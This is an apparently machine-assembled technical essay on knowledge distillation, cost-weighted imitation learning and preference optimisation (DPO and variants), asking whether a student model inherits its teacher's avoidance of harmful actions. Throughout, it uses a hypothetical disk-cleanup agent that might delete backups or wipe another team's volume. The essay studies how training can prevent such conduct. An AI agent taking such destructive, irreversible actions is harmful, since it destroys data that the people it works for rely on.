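Researchers have disputed how badly label smoothing harms distillation. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) found that students of smoothed teachers were about as accurate as other students, or more accurate. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) traced the conflict to temperature, since distillation from a smoothed teacher stops working well at high temperatures. The dispute is about the students' accuracy, not how they rank the wrong answers.

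### Recovering facts from other examples

The best recent evidence that soft labels carry hidden information comes from an experiment with labels that a student could not infer from other examples. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained teachers on inputs with randomly assigned labels, which the teachers could only memorise. They then trained students on the teachers' soft labels for some of the inputs and tested the students on the rest.

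In one experiment, the teacher was GPT-2, an early language model, which memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each assigned at random to one of 1,000 classes. A student that saw soft labels for 80% of the sequences classified 65% of the rest correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Students that saw 50% and 20% of the sequences classified 52% and 21% of the rest correctly, respectively.

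Suppose a linear teacher computes a single score, $z=w\cdot x$, from an input $x$ and $d$ weights $w$, and answers yes if the score is positive. Each score gives the student one linear equation in the $d$ unknown weights. With $d$ linearly independent examples, the student can solve for all the weights and so reproduce the teacher on every input, including those the teacher memorised and the student has never seen. A hard label gives only the sign of $w\cdot x$, which leaves many possible sets of weights.

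Such a teacher can memorise up to about $2d$ random labels, which is more than the student needs to see. In the experiment, a teacher with 1,600 weights memorised about 2,000 labels. A student trained on the teacher's logits for about 1,600 of them got at least 99% of the other 400 right.

Behrens and Zdeborová also tried to locate the information, using small neural networks and 100 classes. When they removed all examples of one class from the student's training, its accuracy on that class stayed high, much as with the missing 3s. When they kept those examples but set the class's probability to zero in the labels of all the others, accuracy on the class collapsed. Setting even the smallest of the 100 probabilities to zero did serious damage in cases where the student would otherwise have recovered the teacher completely.

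This seems to contradict the finding of Tang and colleagues that the lowest probabilities are noise. One difference is that a zero gives the student a false target, whereas Tang and colleagues replaced the low probabilities with their average. The tasks also differ. Recognising new photographs depends on general patterns, which the few most similar classes may capture well enough, while recovering arbitrary facts requires reconstructing the teacher much more exactly. A general reluctance to delete backups may be like those patterns, and a rule against touching one particular volume may be closer to an arbitrary fact. If so, a student trained with the low probabilities cut off could still learn the general reluctance without learning the rule about that volume.

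A student that copies its teacher's scores closely can also inherit gaps in the teacher's knowledge. In another experiment, teachers learned sums in which the numbers wrap around at 113, as hours do at 12. Some memorised their training sums without finding the general rule. At a temperature of 10, their students did no better than the teachers on new sums, despite training five times as long. At a temperature of 0.1, where soft labels are almost hard labels, students with enough examples found the rule themselves.

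These experiments used artificial data, and most paired students with teachers of the same architecture. The GPT-2 students never recovered their teacher completely.

### When the student sees only samples

Most recent distillation of language models uses text written by the teacher, as Lu and Liu point out, so the student never sees the teacher's probabilities. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, distilled GPT-2 into a smaller model using biomedical questions. Students trained on one sampled answer per question gave a narrower range of answers than the teacher. With five answers per question, the students' variation tracked the teacher's more closely, but the fit was still poor ($R^2$ rose from 0.07 to 0.14). In a separate test with the training answers and starting weights held fixed, the students' answers varied very slightly more than the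 teacher's, so the narrowing may depend on the set-up.

A narrower student may delete the backups less often than its teacher, but only because it drops rare actions in general. It could also lose a rare but valuable behavior, such as stopping to ask for help.

In small classifiers, however, Cui and Pei found that students trained only on the teacher's top answer had nearly the same entropy as the teacher, on handwritten digits and four other datasets. This is limited evidence in favour of hard labels, because entropy doesn't depend on which option has which probability. A student could match the teacher's entropy exactly while swapping the probabilities of compressing the logs and deleting the backups.

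### From classes to actions

A classifier's probability for a wrong answer reflects how closely it resembles the right one, not how much harm it would do. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies a deadly mushroom that looks very like an edible one. The edible species will probably have the highest probability among the wrong answers, though it is the worst mistake to make. Or suppose the right command is to delete old logs. A command to delete old backups may differ by only one word, so a language model could give it a higher probability than a harmless but irrelevant command to print the date. The low probabilities in a soft label therefore mix actions that the teacher would classify as dangerous with actions that are only irrelevant.

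Soft labels might still pass on avoidance without passing on any judgement of harm. When a teacher samples its actions, its probability for deletion is the rate at which it deletes, and a student that matched this probability in every situation would delete just as rarely. Evidence from classification makes this more plausible, because students can learn a good deal from options the teacher almost never chooses. But real students match their teachers imperfectly, and the experiment with the missing 3s shows that a student can recognise a class well and still get its rate badly wrong.

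The teacher in the digit experiments also had an advantage that an agent's teacher may lack, because every wrong answer for one image was the right answer for another. It had seen thousands of 3s before it scored how much a 2 resembled a 3. Wiping another team's volume may be wrong in every situation an agent's teacher has met, so its score for that command may be based on very little evidence.

A direct test would use two teachers that make the same choices, only one of which has learned that deleting the backups is terrible. Students would train on each teacher's soft labels in situations where neither teacher deletes anything, then be tested in situations that make deletion tempting. Müller and colleagues came closest to this design. They used two teachers of similar accuracy, one of which had lost most of the distinctions among wrong answers, but they measured the students' accuracy,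 which counts every wrong digit the same.

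## The case for teaching how bad each action is

A student smaller than its teacher has to make some mistakes, and neither hard labels nor soft labels indicate how bad each mistake is. Suppose a student matches its teacher in the disk example, except that it moves one percentage point of probability from clearing the cache to a command that the teacher would issue one time in a million. The KL divergence rises by about 0.01 nats, whether that command prints the date or deletes the backups. Training on hard labels also penalizes the two errors equally.

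Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, make this complaint about DAgger, a method in which the teacher labels the situations that the student reaches. Their example is a car learning to drive near the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the teacher keeps going straight, which is very easy to copy. In a run of 100 steps, a student that drives off the cliff on the first step disagrees with the teacher once and agrees 99 times. Ross and Bagnell argue that even a crude estimate of how bad each error is could produce a better driver.

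### Trying an action and letting the teacher finish

Their method, AggreVaTe (short for "Aggregate Values to Imitate"), trains the student on the expert's cost-to-go. This is the expected total cost of taking an action now and letting the expert act from then on, so it is an action value with the sign reversed. The method works in rounds:

1. The current student acts until a randomly chosen step. In the first round the expert does this part.
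2. At that step the system tries some action, which may be one the expert would never take.
3. The expert takes over until the end of the run, and the trainer adds up the costs.
4. The trainer stores the situation, the step, the action and the cost. After many such runs, a new student trains on all the examples so far to choose actions with a low cost-to-go.
5. The next round starts with the new student. At the end, the trainer keeps the student that did best on validation runs.

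In the simplest version of step 4, a model learns to predict the cost-to-go by minimising squared error, and the student takes the action with the lowest prediction. In the disk example, compressing the logs would produce a low cost-to-go, because the teacher can then carry on as usual. Deleting the backups would produce a high one, because even the teacher can't restore them.

The method rests on an identity called the performance difference lemma. Let $R_T$ and $R_S$ be the expected total rewards of teacher and student over $H$ steps. Let $V_t(s)$ be what the teacher would expect to collect from situation $s$ at step $t$ onwards, and $Q_t(s,a)$ what it would expect if the first action were $a$. Then

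$$R_T-R_S=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb E\big[V_t(s_t)-Q_t(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situations and actions in the student's own runs. To see why, imagine that the student acts for the first few steps and the teacher finishes the run. Moving the handover one step later changes the expected total by exactly one term of the sum. Moving it from the start of the run to the end replaces the teacher with the student. Each action therefore costs $V-Q$, which is zero for a harmless mismatch and enormous for a catastrophe.

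AggreVaTe's guarantee follows from this identity. It looks much like the guarantees for plain imitation, but $\varepsilon$ has a different meaning:

| Method | What $\varepsilon$ measures | Worst-case extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Share of mismatches on the teacher's runs | About $\varepsilon H^2$ |
| DAgger | Share of mismatches on the student's runs | About $\varepsilon Hu$ |
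| AggreVaTe | Average excess cost per step on the student's runs | About $\varepsilon H$ |

Here $u$ is the most that a single mismatch can add to the total cost. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the student disagrees with the teacher 1% of the time. The bound for behavioural cloning is 100, the highest possible total cost. DAgger's bound is also about 100 if one mismatch can ruin the whole run, which makes $u$ about 100. If each mismatch adds 0.05 to the total cost on average, AggreVaTe's $\varepsilon$ is 0.0005 and its bound is 0.05. If each adds 50, its bound is 50. Cost information makes the training loss depend on how much harm mistakes do, but it doesn't reduce the harm of a given mistake.

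Foster and colleagues showed that the bound for cloning can be too pessimistic when the student can represent its teacher's policy. The argument for teaching the student how bad each action is applies better to students that can't.

AggreVaTe can fail when the student can't do what the expert does, which Ross and Bagnell illustrate with two roads to the same place. The short road is narrow, with a cliff on either side, and the long one is safe. The expert takes the short road and never falls, but no student can drive it safely. The expert's cost-to-go is still lower on the short road, because it is calculated as if the expert will drive the rest of the way, so the student takes that road and falls. A disk agent could make the same mistake if its teacher sometimes moved the backups to a temporary folder, cleaned up, and moved them back, because the first step has a high value only for an agent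 that will reliably move the backups back. Ross and Bagnell also describe a variant that measures the cost of letting the student finish, and suggest it for cases where no available student is as good as the expert.

The method also requires many runs, because each one yields the cost-to-go of only one action in one situation, whereas DAgger gets a label at every step. With random exploration and squared-error training, the bound also grows with the square root of the number of actions. Measuring how bad a harmful action is, such as deleting the backups, requires taking it, at least in a simulator. Ross and Bagnell suggest starting with plain imitation and using cost-to-go to refine the result.

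*Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman et al., 2017) adapted the method to neural networks. On a task of working out the structure of handwritten algebra from images, a recurrent network trained on the expert's cost-to-go scored 0.924, while the same kind trained on the expert's choices scored 0.813. The first network also trained on situations it had reached itself, so the gain may not come entirely from the costs. DAgger scored 0.832, but with a different type of model.

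Sun and colleagues also give an example of how a value can rule out a whole family of actions. An agent must find the best leaf of a large binary tree. If the expert's value for going left at the root is better than its value for going right, the agent never has to search the right half. The same holds at every branch, so the agent's total loss while learning grows with the logarithm of the tree's size. In reinforcement learning without an expert, it grows at least as fast as the square root of the tree's size.

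Students trained this way can outperform their teachers. Sun and colleagues' best student beat its teacher by 25% at balancing a pole on a cart, because values can show that another action is better than the teacher's choice. This can be a drawback when the student should learn what the teacher avoids. If a careful administrator never deletes the backups but the cost function counts only free disk space and time, training on those costs does not teach a student to keep the backups, whereas copying the administrator's choices would.

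### Weighting the situations in which a mistake could be fatal

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, wanted students simple enough for software to prove things about them. They chose decision trees, which reach an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. Their method, Q-DAgger, keeps DAgger's labels but gives each situation a weight:

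$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

Each situation's weight is the gap between the teacher's value for that situation and its value for the worst action available there. VIPER, which trains decision trees, draws training examples in proportion to this weight. A tree with few branches then uses them mostly where a mistake could be serious.

Bastani and colleagues built an example to show how badly counting mismatches can fail. An agent has 30 steps and starts at position 0 in a row numbered from −9 to 9. A goal just below position −8 is worth 30 points, position 9 is worth slightly less, say 29.5, and position −9 is worth nothing. Reaching any of these three places ends the run. The teacher walks left to −8 and then steps down to collect the 30 points. Even at position 8, one step from the 29.5 points, it would turn back, because it would still have time to reach the goal worth 30.

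Suppose the student can learn only "always go left" or "always go right". Always going left matches the teacher in nine decisions out of ten, but it earns nothing because the one mismatch, at −8, makes the student walk past the goal. Always going right matches the teacher in only one decision out of ten but earns 29.5. Training the student to minimize mismatches therefore selects "always go left", the worse of the two.

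The performance difference lemma gives the right answer. The first eight steps to the right lose nothing, because a teacher that took over could still collect 30. The ninth loses half a point, while the other student's single mismatch loses 30.

However, the theorem that Bastani and colleagues prove about this example uses these exact losses, while Q-DAgger trains with the simpler weight. That weight depends on the worst action in a situation, regardless of which mistake the student makes. In the example, trying to step down anywhere else ends the run with nothing, so the worst action loses 30 at every position where either student disagrees with the teacher. The weighted mismatches total 30 for always going left and 270 for always going right, so the useless student, which always goes left, again scores better.

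The disk agent would have the same problem. If clearing the cache is worth 10, compressing the logs 9.9 and deleting the backups −1,000, the weight is 1,010 whether the student mistakenly compresses the logs or deletes the backups. The student learns to copy its teacher very carefully on disks that hold backups, but the weight does not identify deletion as the action to avoid.

The weight still helps a great deal when the student is small. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459.

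*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared behavioural cloning, DAgger and Q-DAgger across about 40,000 distilled students. Q-DAgger did best on Atari games in which the student sees a list of objects, though only about 400 of the students played those. DAgger did best on simulated robots, where Q-DAgger could not be used because it needs a value for each of a limited set of actions. Many teachers, such as those trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, also don't estimate a value for each action.

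Knowing how bad each action is can also show how much reward a finished student has lost. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, converted neural networks into short logic programs. One guarantee limits the lost reward using only the share of mismatches, where the student's action differs from the teacher's. This limit is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so with a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99, it no longer rules out a total loss once mismatches exceed 1%. A second guarantee uses how much the student would gain by taking the teacher's action at each mismatch. On a task with a key and a door, it was typically about 13,700 times tighter and gave a useful limit in all fifteen trials. It could be computed exactly because the task had only 16,944 situations.

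In a more practical test, *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) distilled a neural controller for an offshore wind farm into a model that engineers can read. One student learned to match the controller's power settings. A second gave more weight to moments when the controller had earned more than a simple price rule would have. Both fitted the controller equally well, but in simulations based on real data the weighted student lowered the average penalty for delivering the wrong amount of power by almost 8%. The worst 15-minute period cost €193.24 per megawatt of capacity with either student. The weights favour moments when the controller did well, so there was little reason to expect them to prevent the worst losses.

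### Why regression on values lost in Atari games

If the size of the harm matters, the most direct approach is to train the student on the teacher's whole value vector. Rusu and colleagues compared this with the alternatives on four games, using students with the same architecture as their teachers. The table gives each student's score as a percentage of its teacher's.

| Training target | Breakout | Freeway | Pong | Q*bert |
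|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value vector, squared error | 33.9 | 99.4 | 94.4 | 122.2 |
| Best action only | 77.6 | 101.4 | 94.9 | 147.6 |
| Probabilities computed from values, KL | 94.7 | 103.5 | 100.9 | 155.0 |

Students trained on the value vector did worst in every game, even though the other two targets can be computed from it. An Atari agent acts many times a second, so its moves often have almost equal values. Rusu and colleagues explain that squared error gives such small differences very little weight. The values also have no fixed scale, which makes them harder to predict.

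Suppose the teacher's values are 10.00 for clearing the cache, 9.98 for compressing the logs and −100 for deleting the backups. A student that swaps the first two values has a squared error of 0.0008 and chooses the wrong command. A student that puts deletion at −95 has a squared error of 25, about 30,000 times as large, and still chooses correctly. Regression therefore mostly fits the exact size of large values.

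The winning method's temperature of 0.01 turns the gap of 0.02 into a gap of 2, which makes the cache about 7 times as likely as the logs. A student that swaps their probabilities now has a KL divergence of about 1.5 nats, which is a large error. But an action one point worse than the best gets a probability of about $10^{-44}$, and the probability of deletion, which is 110 points worse, is so small that a computer rounds it to zero. Both are effectively zero in training. These targets distinguish finely between good actions but contain almost no information about how bad the others are, so their success is not evidence that soft labels teach a student what the teacher avoids.

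Regression may even have been the better method for teaching avoidance. A student whose scores were off by five points would play Breakout badly but would still score deletion far below the other commands. Rusu and colleagues did not test this, since they measured only game scores. They also chose the temperature by trying four settings on the same games, which gave the KL method some advantage.

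The ranking of the three methods may not hold in other settings. *Improving Online Reinforcement Learning via Bidirectional Behavior Prior Distillation* (2026) compared KL with squared error on the actions themselves. KL worked better for a stochastic policy, and squared error for a deterministic one.

### What a good score can hide

A score adds up everything that happens in a run, so a rare disaster barely affects it. If a disk agent deletes the backups in one run in 1,000 and succeeds in the rest, its success rate is still 99.9%. The Atari tests were even less sensitive, because every agent took a random action 5% of the time.

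A student can also score well by playing differently from its teacher. The Q*bert student that scored 155% must have done so, and its score doesn't show whether it kept the teacher's avoidances. Conversely, *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) reports that as students copied a flawed teacher more exactly, their reward first rose and then fell, because they had begun to reproduce its wrong decisions.

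Averages over many tasks also hide failures. Rusu and colleagues trained students with a fifteenth of the teacher's parameters, which averaged 101.7% of the teacher's score over ten games but only 49.4% in Space Invaders.

*Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (Khosravi, Demirel and colleagues, 2025) reports a study at Ericsson that distilled an agent that sets the transmission rate of mobile connections. The study used the same KL method, with probabilities computed from values. A student about 30 times smaller than its teacher stayed within 1% of the teacher's data throughput in all three test scenarios, but in two of them its rate of failed transmissions was 6.5% higher than the teacher's. A slightly larger student had equally good throughput and 6.6% fewer failures in one scenario, so throughput alone would not have distinguished the two students.

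Bastani and colleagues built a decision tree that played a simplified Pong perfectly in every test. Verification software then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position. The researchers added one branch to the tree, and the software proved that the repaired tree never loses.

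### Reading values from probabilities

A developer who has only the teacher's probabilities may still be able to recover something about its values. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, start from a known result about entropy-regularised agents. Such an agent maximises its reward plus $\beta$ times the entropy of its policy, which keeps it from becoming completely predictable. Its best policy is a softmax of its action values with $\beta$ as the temperature:

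$$\pi(a\mid s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta},\qquad V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

Here $V(s)$ is a smoothed maximum, a little above the value of the best action. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

So for this kind of teacher, temperature times log-probability equals the action's value minus the value of the situation. If the temperature $\beta$ is 1 and the teacher is $e^{10}$ times as likely to clear the cache as to delete the backups, deletion is 10 points worse. Bastani and colleagues rely on this relation to substitute log-probabilities when a teacher has no action values. The value of every situation is then zero, so the weight becomes $-\log\min_a\pi(a\mid s)$. This might work for a game with three moves, but a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, some of them absurd in almost any situation, so the weight would be a poor measure of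 danger.

The relation also doesn't determine the scale of the values, because multiplying every value and $\beta$ by ten leaves the probabilities unchanged. A developer who doesn't know $\beta$ therefore can't tell from a very low probability whether an action is 10 points worse than the best one or 10,000. Very low probabilities can also be too small to store. With $\beta$ at 1, an action 1,000 points worse than the best has a probability of about $10^{-434}$, which standard number formats round to zero. Logits or log-probabilities can represent such a gap easily.

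Rafailov and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, any language model's logits are the optimal action values for some reward. *Supervised Optimism Correction* (2025) also treats logits as implicit action values. But Rafailov and colleagues add that the reward may not be well behaved, and it need not have anything to do with harm. A model trained only to predict text gives a low score to whatever people seldom write.

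When developers train a language model for reward with a KL penalty, the result is clearer. The action value then includes $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training. A command can therefore have a low score because it leads to a bad outcome or because the earlier model rarely wrote it. Rafailov and colleagues derive an expression that separates the two:

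$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

The left side is the change in the log-probability during training, multiplied by $\beta$. The probability of a command to print the date may change little if it was always improbable, but if deletion became far less probable, the training reward penalized it. A student that receives only the final probabilities can't see this difference, but a developer with the models from before and after training can compute it. The formula is exact only for a model that has reached the optimum.

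### When every option is bad

Softmax discards the overall level of the action values, so probabilities can't show that every option is bad. Suppose the disk agent's teacher has a $\beta$ of 1 and works on two servers. The second server's disk is failing, and any command that writes to it will destroy customer data.

| | Clear cache | Compress logs | Delete backups | Wipe volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
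| Value, healthy server | 10 | 9 | 0 | −2 |
| Value, failing server | −90 | −91 | −100 | −102 |
| Probability on either server | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00003 | 0.000004 |

The value of the situation, $V$, falls from 10.3 to −89.7 on the failing server, but a student that copies the probabilities perfectly will still clear the cache 73% of the time. A student that has learned the value vectors could follow a simple rule, such as calling an administrator whenever the best available value is below −50. The rule would depend on accurate values, which are doubtful for actions the teacher has never tried.

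The missing level matters less if the teacher can choose a safe option. Suppose "stop and ask" is a fifth command, worth 0 on both servers. The teacher would choose it about 3 times in 100,000 on the healthy server and almost always on the failing one. The soft labels for the two servers would differ sharply, and a student trained on them could learn when to stop without learning any values. So a developer who can train only on probabilities has a good reason to give the teacher a safe option.

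Earlier decisions also contain some of the missing information. If the teacher had to choose which server to connect to, the value of each choice would include the value of the situation it leads to. The two choices would differ by 100 points, and the teacher would almost never choose the failing server. A student could learn to avoid that server from the soft labels for this decision. But if the student were on the failing server anyway, the labels there wouldn't show that the situation was bad.

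Studies of language models treat the missing level as a technical matter. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) proves that, for an optimal policy, logits and action values are the same once each has its average in that situation subtracted. This is enough for the paper's purpose of rewarding some tokens more than others. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes a language model's logits and trains them further as action values. It notes that the value of the situation "can be arbitrarily inaccurate" at the start. The paper considers ways to keep training stable while the level is corrected, but finds them unnecessary in its experiments.

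Relative values are more useful for some purposes. Bruninx and colleagues chose not to weight their examples by the controller's raw earnings, because some periods lose money whatever the controller does. For example, if the previous day's forecast overestimated the wind, the controller may have little choice but to produce as much power as possible. Comparing its earnings with those of the simple price rule shows where the choice of action made a difference. The raw level is more useful for deciding whether the agent should act at all.

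A trainer can supply the two parts separately. *Proximal Policy Distillation* (2024) describes methods in which the student learns the teacher's probabilities through a KL loss and the teacher's value for each situation through squared error. On the failing server, such a student would have both the 73% probability of clearing the cache and the value estimate of −89.7. It would still clear the cache unless the developer also made its behaviour depend on the estimate.

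## The case for labelling bad actions as bad

A trainer who wants the disk agent to leave the backups alone can show it the deletion command and mark it as wrong. Hard and soft labels from the teacher's own cleanups don't mark any command as wrong. An explicit rejection distinguishes running the command the teacher rated terrible from acting on the volume that nobody noticed. Unlike cost-weighted imitation, it doesn't require the trainer to put a figure on the harm.

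Rejections come in two main forms. A comparison shows two actions or answers and records which is better. An unwanted demonstration is a whole run of a task marked as one to avoid.

### What a comparison reveals

Trainers usually interpret comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a score $r$ and assumes that

$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}=\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

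This is a softmax over two options. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%. Trainers find the scores that make the labels most likely.

Suppose two teachers score three of the disk agent's commands. They agree on everything except deletion, which Teacher B rates a hundred times as bad as Teacher A does.

| | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|
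| Score for clearing the cache | 1 | 1 |
| Score for compressing the logs | 0 | 0 |
| Score for deleting the backups | −10 | −1,000 |
| Label for logs against deletion | Logs | Logs |
| Full ranking | Cache, logs, deletion | Cache, logs, deletion |
| How often deletion beats logs | 1 in 22,000 | Effectively never |
| Highest acceptable risk of deletion | 9% | 0.1% |

Only the graded scores show how far apart the teachers are. A single label shows only which of two scores is higher, and a full ranking shows only the order of the scores. Repeated comparisons could in principle reveal the size of the gap, but someone would have to query Teacher A tens of thousands of times to see a difference. Even then, Teacher B would look the same as a teacher with a score of −100,000.

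The last row shows why this matters. Suppose a script clears the cache but deletes the backups with probability $p$, and the alternative is to compress the logs, worth 0. For Teacher A, the script is worth $(1-p)-10p$ on average, so it is better than compressing the logs if $p$ is below 1 in 11. For Teacher B, $p$ has to be below 1 in 1,001. A student trained only on the ranking can't determine which limit applies.

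*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves more generally that no algorithm that learns only from labels of the form "this answer is better" can always pick the best of the models available to it. In the proof, one model gives the better answer to one prompt, and a second model gives the better answer to another. Two developers agree on which answers are better but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their labels are identical, so the algorithm picks the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of them.

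### Why DPO asks for an unlimited gap

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO scores an answer by the scaled change in its log-probability during training, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

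This loss helps teach avoidance because halving the probability of the rejected answer reduces the loss exactly as much as doubling the probability of the preferred one, even if the rejected answer's probability is already one in a million. A KL loss on soft labels would barely change if such a small probability were halved.

The drawback is that the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, trace this to the Bradley-Terry model, in which only an infinite gap gives a preference probability of exactly 1. Preference data often contain only one label per pair, so every preference looks certain. Changing $\beta$ can slow the gap's growth, but it doesn't set a finite target.

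In practice the pressure fades as the gap grows, because it is proportional to $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$. At a gap of 10 it is about 11,000 times weaker than at the start. The final gap therefore depends on the settings and on when training stops. Teachers A and B would supply the same labels, so a student trained the same way on either would end up with the same gap.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes an alternative called IPO, which uses a squared penalty to keep the gap finite. But IPO sets the same target gap for every pair, whether the rejected command misspells a file name or deletes the backups.

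### Keeping the strength of a preference

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (Furuta et al., 2024) replaces the yes-or-no label with a probability $\hat p$, between 0.5 and 1, that the first answer is better. This could be the share of raters who prefer that answer, though in the paper's experiments a language model, PaLM 2-L, supplied it. An earlier method, conservative DPO, stops widening the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards once the student's implied preference matches $\hat p$, so a label of 70% gives a target gap of 0.85. The newer method instead multiplies the gap inside the DPO loss by $2\hat p-1$. An evenly split pair then has no effect on training, and a nearly unanimous one has almost its full effect.

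Furuta and colleagues tested the methods on several datasets, including Anthropic's conversations about harmful requests. On those conversations, an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to PaLM 2-L's 77.7% of the time with the new method, 75.4% with DPO and 75.0% with conservative DPO. The same change to IPO raised its win rate from 80.4% to 87.2%. On a planning task, the new method won 72.4% of comparisons against GPT-4's answers, DPO 66.2% and conservative DPO only 35.7%. Yet conservative DPO was the best on average at predicting which of two plans the rater would prefer. They explain that a model can fit the preferences accurately while its most likely answer is still poor.

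These labels measure how sure the raters are, not how much is at stake. Nearly everyone would prefer clearing the cache to a misspelled version of the same command or to deleting the backups, so both comparisons would get labels close to 1. The new method also has no finite target for the gap when a label is above 0.5, although it approaches a large gap more slowly when the label is weak.

Fisch and colleagues get a finite target from a reward model $r$, which scores answers and has itself learned from comparisons. Their student minimises

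$$\left(r(y_1)-r(y_2)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}{\pi(y_2)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}\right)^2$$

This is distillation with a squared-difference loss, except that the student matches gaps between scores. If the pairs are varied enough, the best student is the one that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would produce for the same reward.

The researchers tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using 30,000 comparisons with a deliberate length bias. The longer summary won in 20% to 80% of the pairs, depending on the training set. Where it won in half the pairs or fewer, students of reward models outperformed those trained with DPO or IPO, and using five reward models with different biases generally worked best. The advantage was small on ordinary helpfulness data, where the student of five reward models beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2%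 for the DPO student.

The target gap between compressing the logs and deleting the backups would be 10 if Teacher A were the reward model and 1,000 if Teacher B were, and the student could learn the difference. But a reward model fitted to yes-or-no labels has no information about that difference, so it can pass on only the gaps it has inferred.

Whitfill and Slocum therefore collected new data. They showed five labellers more than 25,000 pairs of answers and asked how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. To make the labellers' figures comparable, they divided each person's figures by the standard deviation of that person's figures. In one pair, the worse answer was a spreadsheet error message, and a labeller valued the improvement at 6.34. In another, both answers were accurate but one was more formal, and the improvement was valued at 0.13. Labelling took roughly 6–10%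 longer than simple comparisons. Their method, cardinal DPO, trains the student so that the gap between its scores for the two answers matches the payment.

In the first experiment, labellers compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Cardinal DPO favoured the model the labeller preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, cardinal DPO matched the labeller's choice 92% of the time. In a second experiment, with simulated preferences, cardinal DPO achieved a 50% higher average reward than DPO, and the advantage was largest on pairs where one answer was much better.

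The third experiment used the real payments to train a chatbot. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which each model favoured the better answer.

| Test pairs | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, counted equally | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Weighted by payment | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Differing in substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Differing in style | 66.7 | 55.6 |

Cardinal DPO got about as many pairs right as DPO, but more of the important ones and fewer of the stylistic ones. A developer would want this trade when some errors are much worse than others. It is less clear whether it would work for catastrophes, because the payments were hypothetical, the conversations were ordinary, and large payments were rarer than the Bradley-Terry model implies. A labeller who has never lost a company's backups may also find it hard to say what avoiding the loss is worth.

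### Where the probability goes

DPO penalises probability on the rejected answer but barely constrains where that probability goes instead. Suppose the preferred answer starts with a probability of 0.40 and the rejected one with 0.10. If training reduces them to 0.10 and 0.001, their ratio rises from 4 to 100 and the loss falls, even though the total probability of all other answers rises from 0.50 to about 0.90. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that driving the rejected answer's probability to zero is enough to optimise the loss, whatever happens to the preferred one. Fisch and colleagues prove that the models that minimise the loss can include ones that put almost all their probability on answers that never appear in the training data.

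In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability. This can be harmless if the probability moves to answers that mean the same thing. To see where the probability goes, they trained three small language models on single prompts with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. The preferred word's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every run.

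This happens because of how a language model computes its logits. It represents the text so far as a vector $h$ and each possible next word as a vector $W$, and the word's logit is the inner product of the two. Training on one pair moves $h$ in the direction $W_{+}-W_{-}$, where $W_{+}$ is the vector of the preferred word and $W_{-}$ that of the rejected one, so the words whose vectors point in that direction gain most. Suppose, for simplicity, that a single number measures how negative a word is, with "No" at 1, "Never" at 2 and "Yes" at −1. If "No" is preferred to "Never", $W_{+}-W_{-}$ is $1-2=-1$, which points towards "Yes". The logit of "No" falls, the logit of "Never" falls twice as fast, and the logit of "Yes" rises, so the model learns to prefer "No" to "Never" by becoming less negative.

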